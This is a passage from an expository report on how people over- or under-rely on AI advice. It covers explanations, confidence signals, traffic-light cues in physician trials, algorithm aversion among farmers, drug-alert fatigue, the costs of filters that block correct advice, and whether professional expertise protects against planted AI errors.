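If persuasive explanations are the problem, designers can leave them out and show only the source material. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches by asking 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group was given the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third an LLM's explanation.

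| | Full article | Three paragraphs | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are calculated from the published averages for accuracy and overall acceptance. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, yet people who read the explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as either other group. They also reported more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, though they did not report trusting the explanation more than the other groups trusted their articles or paragraphs.

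The explanations in this experiment were unusually likely to mislead. The researchers told the LLM to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer, so participants may have mistaken a justification for an independent check.

People who saw the paragraphs also rejected more of the right answers, 16% compared with 9% for people who had the full article. They had the most difficulty with answers that drew on several parts of the article, perhaps because they rejected what they could not confirm from three paragraphs.

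In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested in more detail the effect of showing people evidence without a verdict. The task was to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers built an AI assistant that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. This structure let them show people some parts of its output and hide others.

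The researchers ran ten experiments, each with a separate group of about 72 online workers on average, and analyzed the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant's verdicts were right on about 60% of these sentences. Where the verdict was right, search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

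Showing people the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance, while showing a verdict alone caused no statistically significant harm. Another group saw two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, which neither helped nor hurt, possibly because people ignored them.

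Evidence may do less harm than a verdict because it can be sound even when the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they classified cases by the final verdict and did not separately assess the evidence. In farming, the evidence can mislead if the software retrieves a passage about the wrong crop, as KrishokTech's search often did before the team filtered its results. KrishokTech could show farmers the passages it now retrieves, so that they could check the answer's crop and dose against them. Farmers willing to read the passages would benefit most. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people high in need for cognition gained more from explanations that came without a recommendation.

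### Confidence signals

A confidence signal is meant to help people decide which advice to check. It can do this only if the system is wrong more often when its confidence is low. Jain and colleagues ran their assistant 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed on a verdict as its confidence. The assistant was more accurate where this share was higher.

They first used the score to divide the work. The assistant's verdict stood if its confidence was above 62%, and people judged the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the assistant alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people had the search results and quotations. People checked only 15% of the sentences, although several people judged each of those.

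The drawback is that nobody checks the errors the assistant makes with high confidence. Judging by the published accuracy figures, it made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences above the confidence threshold. People therefore never saw more than half of its errors, even though the confidence score was fairly good.

Showing people the score worked less well. Workers who saw a verdict with a confidence score deferred to wrong verdicts even though the score was low for every sentence in the analysis. A low score is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help people find the mistake.

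### A traffic light for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a medical trial of a signal based on other models' opinions. The researchers randomly divided 72 physicians into two groups and gave them six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could choose to consult. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

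The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a colored light.

According to the trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the light was to be based on three models' self-reported confidence scores for the recommendation, averaged by software. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

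| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests |
| Orange | At or above that accuracy, but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Even a green light came with the usual warning about AI errors. All the physicians had at least ten hours of training in using LLMs, including practice in evaluating their output. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the quality of the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

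Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found that flawed advice lowered similar physicians' scores by about 14 points. The new result is good evidence that the cues helped, but the confidence interval includes both small and large benefits.

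The score also measures the quality of diagnostic reasoning, not how often physicians accepted wrong advice. A physician could gain points by listing better evidence while still giving the wrong diagnosis. If the score averages all six cases and the cues affected only the three with wrong advice, the gain on those three would be about 15 points. It would be smaller if the cues also improved answers to the other cases.

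This trial comes close to testing what happens when a system shows users a filter's result. The physician saw an automatic assessment beside each piece of advice, but it came from models rather than rules of the field. If a rule flags a dose for exceeding a stated maximum, the physician can look up that maximum. The light showed a level of confidence, and the physician had to work out what was wrong. Rules and models also miss different errors, so physicians might learn to rely on the two kinds of signal differently.

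The trial cannot show how much the light contributed, because everyone who saw it also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy. That figure alone might have made physicians more careful. Separating the effects would take at least two more groups, one with only the light and one with only the accuracy figure.

Planted errors may also have made the light look more useful than it would be in practice. GPT-5.1 helped rate recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had inserted the errors. GPT-5.1 might be less likely to detect its own mistakes, and the other two models might miss some of the same ones.

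For filters, the most important cases are those where wrong advice gets a reassuring signal. The abstract reports only the overall difference between the groups, although the registered plan included comparing the cues' effect across the signal's levels. Users could do better overall but worse in those cases. Suppose users see 100 wrong recommendations and follow 40 of them without a signal. With a signal, 80 of the 100 get a red light, and users follow eight of those. The other 20 get a green light, and users follow 16. Users now follow 24 wrong recommendations instead of 40, but they follow 80% of the ones the signal missed, up from 40%.

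The trial's rules may have limited this danger, since the light turned green only when all three models were completely confident. A standard this strict will rarely give false reassurance, but it will also mark much good advice as doubtful. Users who see orange on almost everything may start to ignore it, and six cases are too few to show whether they would.

### Training people to check

Training is meant to improve checking without changing the display. Some courses teach people about the system's weaknesses. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with practice in a web application that included a chatbot. Other courses expose people to failures, as the Berlin experiments did, but people may learn to catch only the type they have seen. General training in using LLMs has limits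 too, since the physicians who lost about 14 points to flawed advice had received it.

Practice at the task may be more useful, because it makes people better at recognizing wrong answers. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers for a third round of experiments, people without help judged 82.7% of sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Some of this gain could have come from weaker workers dropping out.

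The more practiced workers no longer gained significantly from seeing the search results and quotations. On the sentences where the assistant was least confident, workers who saw its full output, including the verdict and confidence score, were now less accurate overall than when they worked alone. An employer who tests a display only on new staff could therefore keep using it after it starts causing mistakes.

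## The view that rejecting good advice is the larger loss

Methods that make people slower to accept wrong advice can also make them reject right advice, as forcing may have done in the experiment with pictures of meals. People who hold the fifth view think this is the larger loss when a system is usually right, because there is far more right advice to reject than wrong advice to accept. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a user who follows them all makes 100 mistakes, and a user who rejects one in nine of the right ones loses 100 good recommendations. If only 20 are wrong, a user who rejects just one in 49 of the right ones loses as many good recommendations as there are wrong ones.

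The dermatology physicians who worked with CORA sometimes rejected good advice and sometimes accepted bad advice. Their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right (10%, calculated by subtraction from the published counts) and in 66% of those in which it was wrong. But slightly more than half of their 128 final errors came in cases where CORA was right.

Each of those questions had a correct answer, so ignoring good advice did harm. At work, the loss depends on what the person does instead. A farmer who ignores good advice on when to spray and sprays a day later may lose nothing.

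### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion* and ran five experiments to find a cause. A 2000 review of 136 studies had already found that algorithms predicted human health and behavior 10% better than people did on average, but people often chose the human forecaster anyway.

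In the first experiment, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They predicted how real past applicants had ranked among their classmates, using eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Before the main task, some participants had no practice, while the rest went through 15 practice cases and saw the results of their own predictions, the model's, or both. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

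The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. But those who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Their confidence in it was about half a point lower on a five-point scale. Seeing their own results did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves, although their errors were larger than the model's.

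Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. They also found it when the alternative to the model was a stranger's predictions. One reason may be that people expect too much of algorithms. Participants with no experience of the airline task thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six exactly right.

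The effect was not always large. In the biggest experiment, among participants who believed the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% chose the model if they had not seen its results, and 55% if they had.

Participants in these experiments had to use the model's predictions for every case or for none, whereas a doctor using decision support can accept one suggestion and reject the next. The results therefore concern the choice of a forecaster and cannot be converted into a rate of underreliance. The model was more accurate than people, but judging by the payments, its predictions in the admissions task fell within five percentiles of the actual result only about 18% of the time, so participants saw it miss repeatedly. People who see a system make one mistake in 50 may be more forgiving, and Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to accept algorithms that are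 nearly perfect.

The findings contrast with those from Berlin, where people who saw an aid fail during training checked it more, possibly because they had to keep working with it. People in these experiments could stop using the aid. If farmers were shown the doses that KrishokTech deletes, some might therefore stop using it.

Giving people some control may keep them from abandoning an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Professional advisers also seem to want some control. The University of Vermont reports that certified crop advisers in North America want AI tools that respect their expertise, not replace them. Most of the extension officers in Ghana valued being able to edit Pezego's drafts.

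### Wheat fungicide in Germany

Farmers who refuse good software may spray more than they need to. In *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025) cite research in which decision support halved fungicide use compared with spraying by the calendar, without raising disease risk. In autumn 2024, they surveyed a representative sample of 250 German arable farmers online to find out whether farmers would take such advice from an AI.

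Each farmer considered three pairs of offers for advice on spraying wheat, with one offer in each pair from a human adviser and the other from an AI tool. Both offers needed the same data and took the same time. Each had a stated past success rate of 85%, 90% or 95%, which was how often the advice had left a farm financially better off than its previous practice. The farmers then used a slider to indicate what they would pay. They also rated statements about AI, 16 of which measured anxiety about it.

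Farmers who were more anxious about AI would pay less for its advice at the same success rate, and many preferred the human adviser even when the AI had the better record. *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?*, a later account of the study, estimates that for most farmers to value the AI as much as the adviser, it would have to perform 11% to 30% better, or cost 21% to 56% less if it performed equally well.

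Most of that first range is above anything the farmers saw, since the widest gap in the survey was 95% against 85%, a relative improvement of about 12%. Improvements that large may also be impossible for many farmers, because even a perfect AI would be only about 11% better than an adviser who succeeds 90% of the time.

Whether the farmers were irrational is less clear. Most reported good or excellent experiences with their human adviser over the past five years, and rather bad ones with older software. They may have doubted that a tool would achieve its stated success rate on their own fields. Farmers can also work with the same adviser for decades, and Massfeller and colleagues suggest that they may fear damaging that relationship.

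The harm from this preference depends on the gap between the two advisers' success rates. A farmer who chooses a human with a 90% success rate over an AI with 95% gives up about five good outcomes in 100. A farmer who has no adviser and sprays by the calendar could lose many more by refusing the AI.

### A ChatGPT plot in Nebraska

The German survey used hypothetical success rates, but researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln tested an AI's advice on a real crop, in a contest called Testing Ag Performance Solutions (TAPS). Teams decide on seed, fertilizer, irrigation and sales, and university staff carry out their decisions on small plots in the same field. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o information about the soil, the weather and past results, and asked it to manage a plot through the season.

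Walters (2026) reports in *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* that the plot managed by ChatGPT ranked in the top third for yield and produced significantly more than the average farmer-managed plot. However, it was not the best for profit or input efficiency, and it used irrigation water less efficiently than average. Simple decisions about when to sell the grain, which ChatGPT did not make, held down the plot's profit. ChatGPT also lacked some information that a farmer would want, such as live weather forecasts and the cost of irrigation.

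High yields are only a partial test of farming advice. *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026) reports that the team's first entry, in 2024, placed seventh for yield, in the top third. This suggests that it competed in irrigated corn, since that year's other Nebraska contests had too few teams for seventh place to rank that high. In the irrigated corn contest, according to TAPS's *Farm Management Competitions Report*, one team harvested 279.6 bushels per acre, well above the average of 262, but lost $47 an acre because it used more nitrogen and water than anyone else. The most efficient team harvested slightly more with about a third of the nitrogen and half the water, and made $134 an acre.

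The Nebraska result partly supports the fifth view. An average farmer who rejected all of ChatGPT's advice would probably have harvested less. But the researchers occasionally adjusted its recommendations when they had information it lacked or when conditions changed, and those adjustments may explain some of the result. The result also comes from one entry in one season, and it cannot show what would have happened to a farmer who followed every recommendation.

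A year later the team did better with newer AI tools that could look up weather and market data, and won the award for highest yield in an irrigated corn contest at Mead, in eastern Nebraska. The AI also suggested fixing a price for the corn early because of new tariffs, and doing so helped the team's profits. Nipuna Chamara, the engineer who led the entry, is not a farmer. His own judgment would have been much worse than an experienced grower's, so he would have lost more by rejecting the AI's advice.

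### Drug alerts and false alarms

A filter can waste good advice by blocking it, or by flagging so much of it that people stop reading the flags. The longest record of the second problem comes from prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against rules about allergies, doses and interactions with other medicines, and warns the doctor if it finds a conflict. The doctor can usually override the warning.

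Clinicians override most drug alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, an average of 11 for each patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening. For drug interaction alerts, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

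The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which frequent, unhelpful warnings lead people to dismiss all of them. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of the alerts in one system were accurate, but many were irrelevant to the patient's situation. The review of shared decision support describes a large medical center where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Later examination found 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept them.

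A high override rate does not by itself prove underreliance. If 92% of alerts are insignificant, a doctor with perfect judgment will override 92% of them. Clinicians may also override an alert and still act on the warning. In 43% of the overridden allergy alerts, the clinician's stated reason was that they had noted the interaction and would take precautions. Some surely did, but others may have picked the reason that was quickest to click. To measure underreliance, researchers would have to establish which alerts were right and what the clinicians did after overriding them.

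Override rates are much lower for some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The published counts imply an override rate of 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and only about 4% otherwise. Clinicians seem to have responded to the patient's history, but a patient who has taken a drug before may still be at risk from it.

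Alerts can therefore help despite the overrides. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all found that alerts improved prescribing.

Designers can prevent overrides by blocking the order. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital whose software checked prescriptions at three levels of severity.

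| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The levels covered different kinds of problem, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of blocking. Still, a reminder that changes one prescription in 100 offers very little protection.

Blocking an order can harm patients when the rule is wrong for them. The review of 69 studies describes an alert that made it nearly impossible to order the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, because the combination can cause bleeding. The alert caused clinically important delays for four patients who needed treatment immediately. At another hospital, surgical wound infections rose after an alert encouraged doctors to shorten the course of preventive antibiotics for heart surgery. The rise may have had another cause, but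 this kind of harm can be expected when a general rule overrides a sound decision.

### The cost of blocking right advice

The same trade-off applies to a filter on AI advice. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. A filter blocks 60 of the wrong ones and 45 (5%) of the 900 right ones. The user now receives 895 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong. The share of right recommendations has risen from 90% to 95.5%, but the user has lost 45 good ones, and an evaluation based only on the advice users receive will not count them.

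Whether the filter is worth having depends on what each kind of error costs. It pays if

60 × a × L > 45 × b × G

where L is the loss from following a wrong recommendation and G is the loss from going without a right one. The other two terms are the shares the user would have followed without the filter, a for the wrong recommendations it stops and b for the right ones it blocks. This assumes that the filter does not change how readily people accept the errors that remain.

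If users follow every recommendation, a and b are both 1, and the filter is worth using as long as a wrong recommendation does more than three quarters as much harm as losing a right one. The hypothetical figures below show how much the result can vary.

| Decision | Loss per wrong recommendation followed | Loss per right recommendation blocked | Net effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a herbicide | $2,000 (dead crop) | $100 (a few days' delay) | $115,500 gain |
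| Timing a fertilizer dose | $50 | $50 | $750 gain |
| Spraying a fast-moving disease | $200 (wasted spray) | $1,000 (lost yield) | $33,000 loss |

A filter that would have saved Wu's sesame could do harm if the company also applied it to urgent disease advice. Designers can set strict rules for products that kill crops and looser ones for decisions where delay is the main danger.

A filter helps less if it mostly stops errors that users would have caught. In the earlier example of crude and plausible errors, the filter removed 60 wrong recommendations, but the user would have caught 57 of them, so it prevented only three wrong actions. If it also blocked 45 right recommendations that the user would have followed, it would be worth using only if a wrong action did more than 15 times as much harm as missing a right one. That could be true of a herbicide, but probably not of a fertilizer date.

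Better models also make a filter harder to justify. Suppose a new model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and the filter still stops 60% of the wrong ones and blocks 5% of the right ones. It then stops 12 errors and blocks 49 good recommendations. Even if users follow every recommendation they see, a wrong one must do about four times as much harm as the loss of a right one for the filter to be worthwhile. About four out of five interventions are false alarms, so if the filter displays warnings instead of blocking, users have good reason to start ignoring them. If a company improves its model without reviewing the filter's rules, a filter that used to help could start doing more harm than good.

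Few developers report how much correct advice their filters block. KrishokTech's dose check rejected none of 38 verified answers, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 8%. The loss from each block depends on what happens next. AgroLLM returns a rejected draft for revision, so the user may still get a good answer after a short wait. A system with expert review can send the case to a person. A farmer who gets no answer may be worse off, especially if he goes back to buying sprays without advice.

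### Reluctance to use a tool and reliance on its advice

Much of the evidence for algorithm aversion concerns people deciding whether to use a system at all, and it may show little about how they treat the system's advice once they use it. Massfeller and colleagues acknowledge that the farmers in their study made hypothetical choices.

Other surveys show low trust alongside growing use. *Farmers Adopt AI While Still Trusting Agronomists Most* (St. James, 2026) reports that only 6% of surveyed farmers named AI as a trusted source for decisions, compared with 56% for technical agronomists. Yet *AI Use Grows Among Farmers, but Trust Remains Low* (Burnette, 2026) reports that 23% of North American farmers use generative AI for farm tasks. The consulting firm McKinsey puts the worldwide figure at 17%, with 4% paying for it. *Farmers Explore AI but Trust Takes Time* (Martin, 2026) describes a survey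 in which 75% of farmers and ranchers had used tools like ChatGPT, nearly half of them at least weekly. The 75% figure is higher partly because it includes anyone who has tried such a tool, for any purpose.

None of these surveys recorded whether farmers followed the advice they received. Wu would have counted among the skeptics if surveyed in his first weeks with the app.

Underreliance among people who have already adopted a system is better evidence for the fifth view. The physicians working with CORA passed up correct answers, clinicians reading MRI scans stuck to their mistakes when the AI could have corrected them, and clinicians in Kenya ignored correct AI alerts.

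The same group can also include some people who are reluctant to use advice and others who rely on it too much. Suppose 100 farmers in a district have access to an app that is right nine times in ten. Eighty refuse to use it, and the other 20 follow every recommendation. If each farmer faces ten decisions a year, the refusers miss 720 good recommendations while the users act on 20 bad ones. A campaign to build trust in the app might help the 80, but not the 20, who already trust it too much.

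## Does professional knowledge protect against wrong advice?

Supporters of expert review expect someone who knows the subject to recognize bad advice, as the agronomist in England did when the LLM confused milling wheat with feed wheat. Human-factors researchers doubt that the expert will look closely enough to notice the mistake. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, similarly points out that human review depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they are not always.

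Researchers can test this by giving professionals wrong advice and counting how many follow it. Most of the evidence comes from medicine.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

Before their traffic-light trial, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians would catch planted errors without any warning signal (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

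The physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references, or ignore them. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

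| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the harm in the flawed cases, because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, physicians given flawed advice named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases, compared with about 90% for the other group. The loss was presumably larger among physicians who read the bad advice. But by the same estimate, physicians given flawed advice still diagnosed most of the flawed cases correctly.

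The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may reflect the lack of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice.

The trial also had no group of physicians who had not taken the course. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the trial shows only that the course did not prevent the problem. Physicians without the course might have done worse, or just as well.

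### Experience in breast imaging

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, an earlier study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had prepared. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

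Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, asked a similar question about radiologists in training. Ten of their 20 residents were in the first three years of training, and the other ten were in the fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident read 15 invented cases, written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo and checked by two radiologists, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening in a year. Every case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and some of these estimates were deliberately wrong.

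| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grading mammograms** | | | |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |
| **Choosing the next step** | | | |
| Residents, years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32 points |
| Residents, years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1 point |

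In the mammogram experiment, the three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. A hospital that monitored its radiologists only while the system was working well could not have distinguished the most experienced from the least by their accuracy. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell about two fifths less in the most experienced group than in the least experienced, but the most experienced radiologists still graded more than half of the images incorrectly.

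The senior residents did much better than that, although they had at most five years of training. One likely reason is that the cases described the findings in words, so the residents never had to interpret an image. A resident who knew what those findings usually mean could see that the risk estimate did not fit. The errors were also large, at least 33 percentage points, and the residents had not first seen ten correct answers in a row.

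Senior residents also recognized which estimates were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, while junior residents' confidence only fell from 4 to 3. Missing an error had the worst consequences in malignant cases, where junior residents chose the right next step 92% of the time when the estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong.

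Both experiments probably exaggerate the size of the problem in ordinary practice. Sánchez notes that the mammogram suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Neither experiment included people reading the same cases without AI, a limitation Dratsch's team acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The residents' study was also small, and because its patients were invented and had no biopsy results, it used the two radiologists' opinions as the correct answers.

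### Pathologists and a real model

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathologists, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The AI model's mistakes were real, not planted. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, the participant followed the model in changing an estimate from one side of 25% to the other. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38.

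Following the model across the line therefore did more harm than good, although average estimates moved closer to the truth. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, and participants could not reliably tell which was which. They gave poor advice less weight but still moved toward it.

Participants with more experience relied on the model less. Their reliance, measured with a version of the weight of advice that runs from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four categories of experience. Someone with more than 15 years of experience would therefore score about 0.18 lower than someone with less than five. Only two participants had less than five years, which makes the estimate for beginners uncertain.

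Adjusting an answer less in response to advice helps only when the advice is wrong. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested some physicians may have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but did not test this.

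### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

In a 2023 experiment reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave 373 consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business case designed so that GPT-4, then the most capable model available, would get it wrong. The consultants, some of whom worked without AI, had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The case's spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in its interview notes changed the answer.

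| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a guide to prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Quality of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Most consultants without AI solved the case, so the consultants had the knowledge it required. Those with GPT-4 spent less time on it and were wrong about twice as often or more. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The shorter times fit that explanation but do not prove it, because GPT-4 also saved time on writing.

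A second expert who read only the finished memo would have had less reason to question a wrong recommendation if it was written with AI. Other consultants from the firm and business students scored each recommendation for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness without knowing the right answer. Among the wrong recommendations, those written with AI scored between one and two points higher than those written without it.

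The researchers chose this task because GPT-4 failed at it, and current models may well solve it, so the figures are not a guide to how often consultants are wrong today. On 18 other tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better answers.

### Three things people call expertise

When an employer says that experts will check the AI's output, "experts" may mean people who know the field, people who have long used the tool, or people who have taken a course on AI. The evidence that such expertise helps differs considerably among these three groups.

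Knowledge of the field is the best-supported protection against wrong advice. The most experienced mammogram readers resisted wrong suggestions better than the least experienced, and the senior residents resisted almost all of them. These studies compared existing groups, so people who stay in a specialty may differ from beginners in other ways. Still, it is hard to see how someone could recognize a wrong diagnosis without knowing medicine.

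Knowledge also affects how much people gain from AI advice. In the pilot described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, the chatbot improved the diagnoses of 65 of the 185 second-year medical students and worsened those of 26. The students who had done worst on their own benefited most. Keeping beginners away from AI would protect them from its errors, but it would also withhold help from the people it benefits most.

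**Experience with the tool** teaches people about its errors only if they find out when it was wrong. Wu came to trust his app more over time. Even professionals who use a system every day can fail to notice that it works badly. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see one patient at a time, so they could not easily work out either figure.

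Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked the consultants how often they had used ChatGPT and how well they understood such tools. Adjusting for their responses hardly changed the results, so differences in familiarity do not explain why the groups with AI did worse. The adjustment does not show whether frequent users were better at resisting the wrong answer.

AI training courses have different aims, and some may increase reliance. The consultants who received a prompting guide were wrong about 11 percentage points more often than those who had GPT-4 without the guide, though chance could plausibly explain the gap (p = 0.08). The guide taught people how to get good results from GPT-4, and it improved their work on tasks that suited the model. It may also have made them more confident in the model on a task where that confidence was misplaced.

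Training that focuses on errors has worked better, though not impressively. In Skitka's flight simulation, students who learned about commission errors followed about a third fewer wrong instructions. The medical students had heard a lecture on AI's limitations, yet those the AI helped and those it harmed both rated it as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their minds without knowing whether the change was for the better.

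*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial by the Pakistani team, with 60 physicians. All of them had also received AI training, so the trial does not show whether training helps. A proper test would randomly assign physicians to AI training or no training, then give both groups AI advice containing the same planted errors.

Courses about AI may also have limited results. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. If doctors are misled about as easily by a colleague, learning how language models fail addresses only part of the problem.

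### Time and information to check

Knowing a subject protects people in two ways. Some errors look wrong at once, as a risk estimate of 10% does beside a description of an obvious tumor. Others come to light only when someone goes back to the evidence, and then the result depends on how often people check as well as on how much they know:

share of errors caught = share of wrong advice checked × share of those checks that reveal the error

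Experts can catch fewer errors than beginners if they inspect less of the advice. For example, an expert who would recognize 90% of errors on inspection but inspects only 30% of the advice catches 27% of the errors, while a beginner who would recognize 40% but inspects all of the advice catches 40%.

An eye-tracking study of mammogram readers suggests that experts sometimes fail to use what they know. Ten screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI, although their knowledge had not changed between the two readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time with the AI. The study was small and included an unusually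 high share of AI errors, but it is the most direct evidence here for the attention account. It concerns omission errors, which a reviewer of written advice can also make.

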